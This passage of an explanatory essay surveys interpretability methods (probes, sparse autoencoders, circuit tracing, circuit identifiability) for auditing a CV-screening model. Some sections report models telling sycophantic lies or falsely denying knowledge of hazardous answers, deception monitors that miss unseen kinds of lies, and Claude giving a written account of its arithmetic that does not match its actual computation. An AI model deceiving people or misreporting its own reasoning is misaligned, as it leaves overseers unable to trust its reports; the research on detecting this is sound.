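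*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that existing probes missed sycophantic lies, but that a probe trained on every kind of lie in the study did well on all of them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend choosing separate probes for specific threats. In their tests, the best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108.

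Both approaches need examples of the deception that the provider wants to catch. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a test set of 72,863 lies and honest replies, in which models sometimes deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Of the three probes tried on those denials, only the one trained on data from the test set detected them. A provider can't train a probe this way for a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet.

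### Sparse autoencoders: finding features without labels

A probe finds only what an analyst thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that searches for features without labels. It rewrites the activations $h$ as a much longer list $f$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants to minimise the error in rebuilding $h$ plus a penalty on the entries of $f$:

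$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes more entries to zero. The aim is to undo superposition. In the earlier example of three features stored as arrows in a plane, the autoencoder would receive only pairs of numbers. If the features rarely occur together, the penalty favours representing each pair with a single arrow, so training may recover all three. A person or a language model then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

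If these features were the network's real concepts, probes built from them should work better than probes on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method from five ordinary ones and probes built from autoencoder features. They chose the autoencoder probes for 14 tasks, and including these probes as an option slightly lowered average performance on new data. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful overall advantage when there were few examples, uneven groups or wrong labels. They often did worse than plain logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

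Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say are very effective and need little compute, and the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

There is also reason to doubt that the network uses these features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data with known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A file that lists features with sensible names is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with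 them. Retraining an autoencoder can also change the list. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

*Position* (2025) argues that the poor results come from tasks where the analyst already knows the concept, and that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown ones, including sources of bias. This division is reasonable. An autoencoder might suggest that the screening model represents military service, which nobody had thought to check. The auditor could then edit any mention of it in real CVs and see whether the recommendations change.

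### What a file can report about a probe

The screening model's provider could report that a linear probe at layer 20 of version 3.1 correctly identified the sex of 540 out of 600 applicants, and give the probe's score on the shuffled labels. It could also report how much the gap in invitation rates between otherwise identical CVs changed when engineers neutralised the probe's direction, and what side effects this had. The probe result shows that the network holds the information, while the change in the gap is evidence about whether the network uses it.

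An entry for a deception monitor would give the threshold, the share of staged deceptive replies it caught, and its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The entry should also list the kinds of deception tested and those the monitor failed on. Barez and colleagues note that probes get worse when moved to another stage of the same model's training, so the provider has to repeat the tests after each update.

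That entry describes a monitored indicator with a known error rate on stated data. It belongs in the monitoring part of the file because it does not describe the steps by which the model turns a CV into a rejection.

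## Circuit analysis: which internal steps produce the output

The fourth audit question is about the steps that lead from a CV to the word "reject". Circuit analysis attempts to trace these steps, which probes and edited activations don't do. A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph (the map of which components feed into which) that analysts believe produces a given behaviour.

### Copying activations from one run into another

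The basic experiment is activation patching. The analyst runs the model on one prompt and again on an altered prompt. They then repeat the first run, but copy in one component's activations from the second. If the output changes, that component carries information about whatever differs between the prompts. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a component $S$ on a prompt $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M\bigl(f(x)\bigr) - M\bigl(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\bigr)$$

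Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $\tilde{h}_S$ are the copied activations, and $M$ turns the output into a single number, such as how much higher the model scores one answer than another.

Suppose each unit of output from the loan network's neuron that computes max(0, debt − 0.5 × income) lowers the score by 2 points. For an applicant who earns 40 and owes 30, the neuron outputs 10. For an altered applicant who earns the same but owes 10, it outputs 0, and the score is 25 points higher. Copying that 0 into the first applicant's run raises the score by 20 points, so $s$ is −20. This neuron accounts for 20 of the 25 points, and the other seven neurons account for the remaining 5.

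The effects add up because the loan network has only one layer of neurons. In a deep network, changing an early component also changes everything that later layers compute from it. The result also depends on the altered prompt. If the two applicants had differed only in postcode, this neuron would have had the same output in both runs, and patching it would have had no effect.

### How GPT-2 picks the right name

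*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The model is GPT-2 small, released in 2019, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher raw score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. For $M$, the researchers subtracted the wrong name's score from the right name's. The average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

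The altered prompts used three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition of "John". The researchers then worked backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time. Three heads in the late layers raised the score of "Mary" the most. These heads attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to. Next, the researchers patched the connections into those heads and found four earlier heads that directed their attention. They repeated this process back towards the start of the network.

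The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
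| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are disabled |

Together, the circuit's heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To test this, Wang and colleagues left the circuit intact and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the altered prompts. The difference in scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of the original difference.

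The researchers measured that figure on sentences from only 15 templates, and they left the MLP layers running throughout. The model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is disabled, so a file that listed only the 26 heads would leave out components necessary for the task.

When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the difference in scores fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. An auditor who disabled a suspicious component of the screening model and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that it had played no part.

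A complete circuit should also behave like the whole model when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed this test when heads were removed at random or in whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, almost as large as the entire original difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit. The share of behaviour recovered is therefore a poor guide to whether an account is complete.

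The circuit helped predict mistakes. If the model relies on repetition, mentioning Mary twice should cause more errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. This is the kind of evidence Sharkey and colleagues ask for, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

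### Finding circuits automatically

Programs can now do much of the searching. One tool, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection from two ordinary runs and one calculation of slopes:

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,\bigl(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{altered}}\bigr)$$

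The estimate is wrong when the slope changes between the two inputs. In the loan example, the total inside the neuron is 10 for the original applicant and −10 for the altered one, and the score falls by 2 points for each unit the neuron outputs. The formula gives −2 × 20 = −40, but the true effect is −20 because the neuron's output cannot go below zero.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. They also say circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own.

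### Attribution graphs

A list of attention heads doesn't tell a reader much, since one head can do several unrelated jobs. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way to trace the steps between features instead. They build an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a long list of features, few of which are active at once, but it learns to imitate what the MLP layers do to the activations. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has up to 30 million features.
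2. They run the prompt and record the active features. Where the replacement's output differs from the original's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference. They keep the attention patterns fixed at their original values.
3. They work back from the output token and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The contribution is the feature's activation times the strength of the connection, so an activation of 3 and a strength of 0.5 give 1.5.
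4. They remove the features and connections with little influence. This usually cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. A person labels the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and groups similar ones together.

With the error nodes included, the graph always reproduces the model's output for that prompt, which proves nothing, because the error nodes would fill the gaps left by a bad replacement just as well. Without them, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. (The researchers left out tokens that were easy to predict.)

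A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

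Such tests check only the broad outline. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over the following layers, so long chains of steps are less certain than short ones.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest case, because researchers can check what a feature does on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph contains parallel routes. One adds approximate values, a number near 36 and a number near 60, to get about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

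Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. The tens digit was still right, which supports the idea of separate routes. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The account is broadly right but doesn't yet predict every answer.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the written explanation didn't match the computation they saw. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic separately. The written method is valid and gives the right answer, so nobody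 could have spotted the mismatch by reading the explanation.

Labelling features was difficult even here. Working from example texts alone, the researchers first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented "6 plus 9". They corrected the label by looking at the full table of sums. There is no such table for checking a label like "leadership experience".

### How often the graphs help and what they cost

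Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that when the method works, a trained person can see the main mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, but needs more time for testing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words.

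If an auditor sampled 200 rejections by the screening model and these figures held, about 50 graphs would be useful, and understanding them would take 50 to 100 hours before any testing. That is manageable, but the figures may not hold for CVs, which are much longer than the prompts in the study. The 50 rejections with useful graphs also wouldn't be a fair sample of the 200. The researchers describe their published examples as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can show.

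The closest published case to a hiring decision is medical. Haiku was given a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. Its answer was visual disturbances. The graph ran from the symptoms to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named, and from there to other signs of the condition. Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features changed the answer to a question about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

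A recruiter would find a graph like that useful, but it came from a textbook case with an obvious diagnosis. When the patient was instead a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from that graph whether the model was comparing possible diagnoses at all.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe prompts on which the method fails. When they asked Haiku which of three years the Second World War ended in, the graph for the answer "B" showed that the model had picked up the letter next to the right year. It didn't show how the model had identified that year, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. According to researchers at OpenAI, this is progress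 but doesn't usually produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

When a request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes over the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused it. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. This matters for hiring, because a candidate may be rejected for something the CV lacks. If mentions of leadership normally suppress a tendency to reject, a CV without them may be rejected because the leadership features are inactive. The analyst can find such features by comparing the CV with a similar one that mentions leadership, but only if they already suspect that leadership matters.

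The researchers warn that a safety audit using graphs has a significant chance of missing an important computation, and that failing to find a problem should reduce suspicion only slightly. Graphs therefore can't settle the fifth audit question, whether a forbidden factor or objective is absent.

### Longer outputs and automated analysts

Each graph explains one token, and the screening model writes perhaps 50 tokens to give a recommendation and then a reason. An analyst could trace every token but would still have to work out how the 50 graphs fit together. The problem is far larger for models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic said in March 2025 that analyzing reasoning of that length would take better methods and perhaps help from AI.

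Access to the tools has improved since then. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a 2026 extension of edge attribution patching that finds circuits for individual prompts, including complex questions in ordinary language, whereas most earlier methods looked for one circuit for a whole task. A method for single prompts better suits a rejected applicant, who wants to know about one decision.

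The survey still lists basic problems. Replacement models only approximate the MLP layers, so their circuits may cover only part of the mechanism. People also have to condense the graphs before they can read them. Studies often report selected examples without saying how often the method failed. Anthropic's figure of a quarter is more informative than most results because it gives a success rate.

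AI systems could do much of the labelling and testing, but it is hard to measure how well they do it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit for Mary and John, including its main groups of heads and how they work together. GPT-5 presents these heads as those reported in earlier publications, and it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley. A test that rewards an AI analyst for finding a famous circuit may therefore be testing its memory, so a fair test needs a circuit that nobody has published.

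### Training models to have readable circuits

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections to trace.

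The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss, a measure of error, at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same general performance.

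One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The model can still do the task when only the circuit is kept, but not when only the circuit is deleted. This explanation is close to what the demanding reading of the AI Act would require, but it covers only a single, very simple behaviour.

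A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. People would be unlikely to guess this weakness from the architecture, and a provider could add it to the file as a known limit.

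Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The quotation circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the network, so those parts may also do other things. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models, and have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

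Researchers have suggested training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other type. A bridge could be limited to one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, to save computing power. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. The screening model is an ordinary model, so its provider can't yet benefit much from this work.

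### Complete understanding or useful parts

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks complete mechanistic understanding, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which seeks interventions that improve safety on measurable tasks. Google DeepMind took a pragmatic approach when it gave less priority to sparse autoencoders after simple probes beat them. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further, calling mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a May 2025 essay (cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026).

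The best argument for tracing circuits is that analysts don't know in advance what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to write rhyming verse word by word and find a rhyme at the end of the line. Instead, features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were active before the line began, and suppressing them produced a line ending in "habit". A probe for "rabbit" could have confirmed this cheaply, but someone would first have had to think of it. (They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.)

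The case against documenting a network's decisions in this way depends partly on whether its computation has a short description. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", much as Lillicrap and Kording conjectured in 2019. If so, better tools would produce larger graphs without making them easier to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading models' written reasoning.

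Nobody has settled this, but a provider writing technical documentation today should side with the pragmatists. If it suspects the screening model penalises career gaps, it can add and remove gaps in real CVs and count how many recommendations change. Circuits, like sparse autoencoders, are more useful earlier, for suggesting what to test. The ambitious programme is still worth funding because no other method attempts to describe the model's internal steps.

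### What a file on the screening model would lack

A provider that rents its language model from another firm may be unable to trace circuits, because tracing requires the model's weights and activations, and the provider usually has neither. Suppose, though, that the screening model uses public weights, a suitable replacement model exists, and the provider traces the word "Reject" for one applicant. The graph runs from features for junior job titles, through features for lack of seniority, to the rejection. When engineers suppress the features for lack of seniority, the recommendation changes to "Invite".

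The file could describe that experiment, which would be good evidence that those features mattered for this CV. It would omit the part of the computation that went into error nodes or that the engineers pruned. It also might not explain why the model attended to the job titles and not to a paragraph about managing a team. If the model then wrote "no leadership experience" as its reason, the engineers would need separate graphs to show how it produced those words.

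Readers of the file would also learn little about how the model handles other candidates. A CV with the same job titles but a longer career might activate other features, and the provider couldn't tell how common the traced path was without tracing many more CVs. The provider would also have to report how many attempts had failed, since including only the successful graphs would make the model look far better understood than it is. Even the one successful graph would depend on an engineer's choices about what to prune, group and label, and another engineer might draw a different one.

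## Whether two analysts would file the same description

Two engineers may draw different circuits for the same rejection because one of them made a mistake, or because the evidence fits both circuits equally well. Statisticians call the second case a problem of identifiability. A provider could then choose which explanation to file, and an authority would have no way of knowing that others existed.

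This can happen in a version of the loan network where neurons A and B both compute max(0, debt − 0.5 × income), and the network refuses anyone for whom their sum is above zero. The network still makes every decision correctly with only A running, only B, or both, so three circuits pass the test. The circuit with both neurons also has two interpretations. It might refuse people when either neuron is on, or only when both are, and no applicant's result can distinguish these because A and B always switch on together. Disabling one neuron would show that either is enough, but it wouldn't show which of the three circuits to file.

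*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on networks trained on true-or-false problems. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation and check it against the field's own criteria. They found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of each circuit, and multiple algorithms that still matched the network when they changed its activations. Larger networks had dramatically more valid explanations.

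### Two circuits for Mary and John

Chen, Jin and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 when it completed the sentence about Mary and John (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026). Their program finds a working circuit, then searches for another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. They also set every connection outside the circuit to zero, which is a harder test than replacing them with typical values.

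Two of the resulting circuits ranked the right name higher every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit across 20 searches.

The overlap between the two circuits appears to be higher than chance in Chen and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as close to chance. GPT-2's graph has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. All 20 circuits also share a core of 11 connections, which would almost never happen by chance. Those 11 alone still gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them gave it 86.7% of the time.

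The core is not strictly necessary, however. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When the researchers barred their program from using any of the three, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good circuits for each order of the names separately ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). An analyst whose prompts all used one order might therefore file a circuit without the core.

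A search that accepts any working set of connections may also find some that could perform the task but that the full model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues think their alternatives are active in normal operation. If they are wrong, passing the usual tests doesn't show that a circuit describes the model's own computation.

A stricter test leaves fewer candidates. With another search method, the least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when the search rewarded only predicting the right name, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token. *how far can observation take us*, a forum post on choosing between circuits, explains that the weaker test accepts so many circuits because two models can agree on the top answer at every position while their probabilities differ completely.

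### One task, 15,840 analyses

Glassbox, an open-source toolkit, can find a circuit for a single prompt and turn it into a compliance document, drafting all nine sections of an Annex IV file. The example report on its package page has the overall status "COMPLIANT", though according to the same page the drafts are not a declaration of conformity. Point 2(d) of the annex is about training data, but Glassbox's website describes it as requiring circuit-level analysis.

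A pre-registered experiment from August 2026 used GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task to measure how much such a document depends on the analyst. The plan covered seven choices an analyst has to make, including the metric, the random seed and the objective of the search. Every option came from published software, and combining them gave 15,840 ways to do the same analysis. Whenever an analysis produced a usable circuit, fixed rules turned it into a structured statement for the file, based on the circuit's size and position in the network, so differences in wording or judgement couldn't affect the result.

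The experiment used two measures of agreement. The flip rate $F$ is the share of all pairs of analyses whose statements differ, and the modal share $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that gave the most common statement. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses gave statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

If five of ten analysts place a behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle, the modal share (the proportion who chose the most common answer) is 50% and the flip rate (the proportion of pairs of analysts who disagree) is 69%.

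In the experiment, 7,561 analyses produced a statement. The flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the network's early layers and the other in its late layers. Agreeing on a metric, the most influential of the seven choices, would lower the flip rate only to 59.4%.

The study also proposes a criterion for filing. The provider lists the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes the rules that turn circuits into statements. It then runs the combinations and may file the most common statement at tolerance $\alpha$ if

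$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

At a tolerance of 10%, nine in ten analyses would have to agree. The GPT-2 statement would pass only at a tolerance of about 59% or more, which no authority would plausibly accept. The criterion is practical because the authority doesn't need to decide which method is right. Its weakness is that a provider could raise the modal share by omitting from the list defensible options that give a different result.

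### How much of the disagreement is real

The 73.2% overstates how often two careful analysts would contradict each other. The statements include the circuit's size, so a small circuit and a large one disagree automatically. With size left out of the statement and only circuits of equal size compared, the flip rate falls to 27.1%. Even that is an average of very different results:

| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Pairs that disagree, at equal size |
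|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% |
| 20 to 2,000 | 2,377 | 34% to 58%, depending on the size |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% |

The statement was the same for all of the largest circuits, probably because a circuit with thousands of connections runs through most of the network. An auditor would learn little from such a statement.

The smallest circuits were 51% accurate, about what guessing between the two names would give, and accuracy rose with size to 95%. A third of the statements came from circuits with 10 connections, at the bottom of that range. A competent analyst who checked accuracy would have rejected those circuits.

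Of the planned analyses, 52.3% produced no statement. These were unevenly spread across the options, so the rest are not a balanced sample. One of the seven search objectives didn't run on this task. But statements based on the circuits that the methods found varied less than statements based on random circuits, which suggests that the methods detect something real.

The experiment covers one small model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, was pre-registered but had not started when the study appeared. Until results from other models are available, 27.1% is the fairer figure to quote, though it is still high for a task researchers have studied for years.

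### Different connections, same mechanism

Analysts who file different circuits may be describing the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. The model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four, which gave five conditions. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

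Circuits for rarer words were larger and used different connections, but circuits from one frequency band also worked on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also supported the conclusion that the models don't have a separate way of copying rarer words.

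To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two separate rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. The tests distinguished the two rules. They can still miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, and they don't cover differences between features inside a component.

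The circuits in the GPT-2 experiment don't look interchangeable in this way. A typical pair gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60% of sentences. But two circuits that are each right on a random 72% of sentences would agree that often by chance, since $0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.60$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015, so knowing which sentences one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones the other got right.

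These results are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed and changed only the data. At matched circuit sizes, a popular alternative method called EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of their three largest models, compared with 79% to 99% for the method they used. Circuits that poor are unlikely to share a mechanism with good ones. Two analysts may well find one mechanism behind different lists of connections if they agree on a method that works, but they may not if each chooses a method freely.

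Whether two analysts agree also depends on how much detail they file. The statement "the model copies whatever followed these words last time" describes all 75 circuits, whereas a list of connections describes only one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) supports describing the algorithm instead of the parts. It tracked circuits in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training, and reports that the algorithms stayed stable even when the components carrying them out changed. Describing the algorithm is easier for copying, which takes one sentence to explain, than for assessing a CV.

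A provider that reports a circuit's accuracy should also specify which connections it left active. In many studies, researchers choose a set of components and keep all their outgoing connections, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### The same task in other words

Rewording the prompts causes a deeper kind of disagreement. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate it from the changes that occur when an analyst merely draws a new sample of similar prompts. They reduce the sampling problem with a better way of scoring connections. EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to connections, so it averages the slopes as if the activation had changed by the same amount at every step from the altered prompt to the original. Wu and colleagues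 weight each slope by how far the activation $a$ actually moved:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,\bigl(a_{k+1} - a_k\bigr)$$

With this method, circuits from repeated samples overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

The model seems to process different wordings differently, so better scoring doesn't solve the rewording problem. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Training sparse models didn't clearly help either.

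Analysts could describe the circuit for each input template separately. That could work for a system whose inputs follow a few fixed forms, but applicants can write a CV in countless ways. Two analysts could each correctly describe the circuit that the screening model uses on their own sample of CVs and still file different descriptions.

### What a stability guarantee covers

Mathematics can rule out some of this disagreement. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap an existing search method in a procedure that guarantees stable results when someone changes a few of the examples. Their program deletes each example with probability $p$, searches for a circuit in what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component that appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs and excludes one that is absent from more than $\tau$. For anything in between it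 makes no decision and leaves the component out. The decisions it does make then hold, with 99.9% confidence, for any change of up to $r$ examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The main experiments on images used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. With these values the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. Anani and colleagues report values of $r$ as high as 59 with larger datasets. At the same $\tau$, an $r$ of 59 requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, so the provider needs enough examples for the remaining 1% to be useful.

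On the Mary and John task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate. The certification procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the program can reuse most of its calculations.

A circuit can be stable under changes to the examples without being the only good explanation. In the loan network with duplicate neurons, a program might test A first, remove it because B duplicates it, and keep B. It would do the same with any set of applicants, so its answer would be stable. A program that tested B first would keep A, and that answer would be just as stable, so both circuits could receive a certificate.

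ACDC, a tool that removes connections one at a time, can produce different circuits depending on the order in which it visits the attention heads. When Chen and colleagues changed the order within each layer, the circuits had 353 connections on average. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. A certificate from Anani and colleagues' method covers the examples, but the analyst still chooses the order, the metric and the search method. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

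### What reporting rules can fix

Peer review has not prevented contradictory explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. The dispute resembles the one over Clock and Pizza. A provider that filed either paper's account before the third appeared would have filed a misleading description.

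Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors, such as testing an explanation on random inputs and reporting the cases where it fails. They also propose tracking which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that a correction to one would flag the claims that rely on it. This would help providers, who have to keep their technical documentation up to date. Lan and colleagues caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

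In a position paper on causal claims about neural networks, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that tests such as removing a component show that the component matters, but not that the proposed mechanism is the right one. They therefore say that researchers who make a causal claim should state that it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false.

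To show that this is not current practice, Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found that none had a section dedicated to such assumptions. They report the same result for a larger set of 30, but the people who coded those papers read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section wouldn't appear. The result for the ten papers is therefore better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, so we can't infer much from it about how common the omission is.

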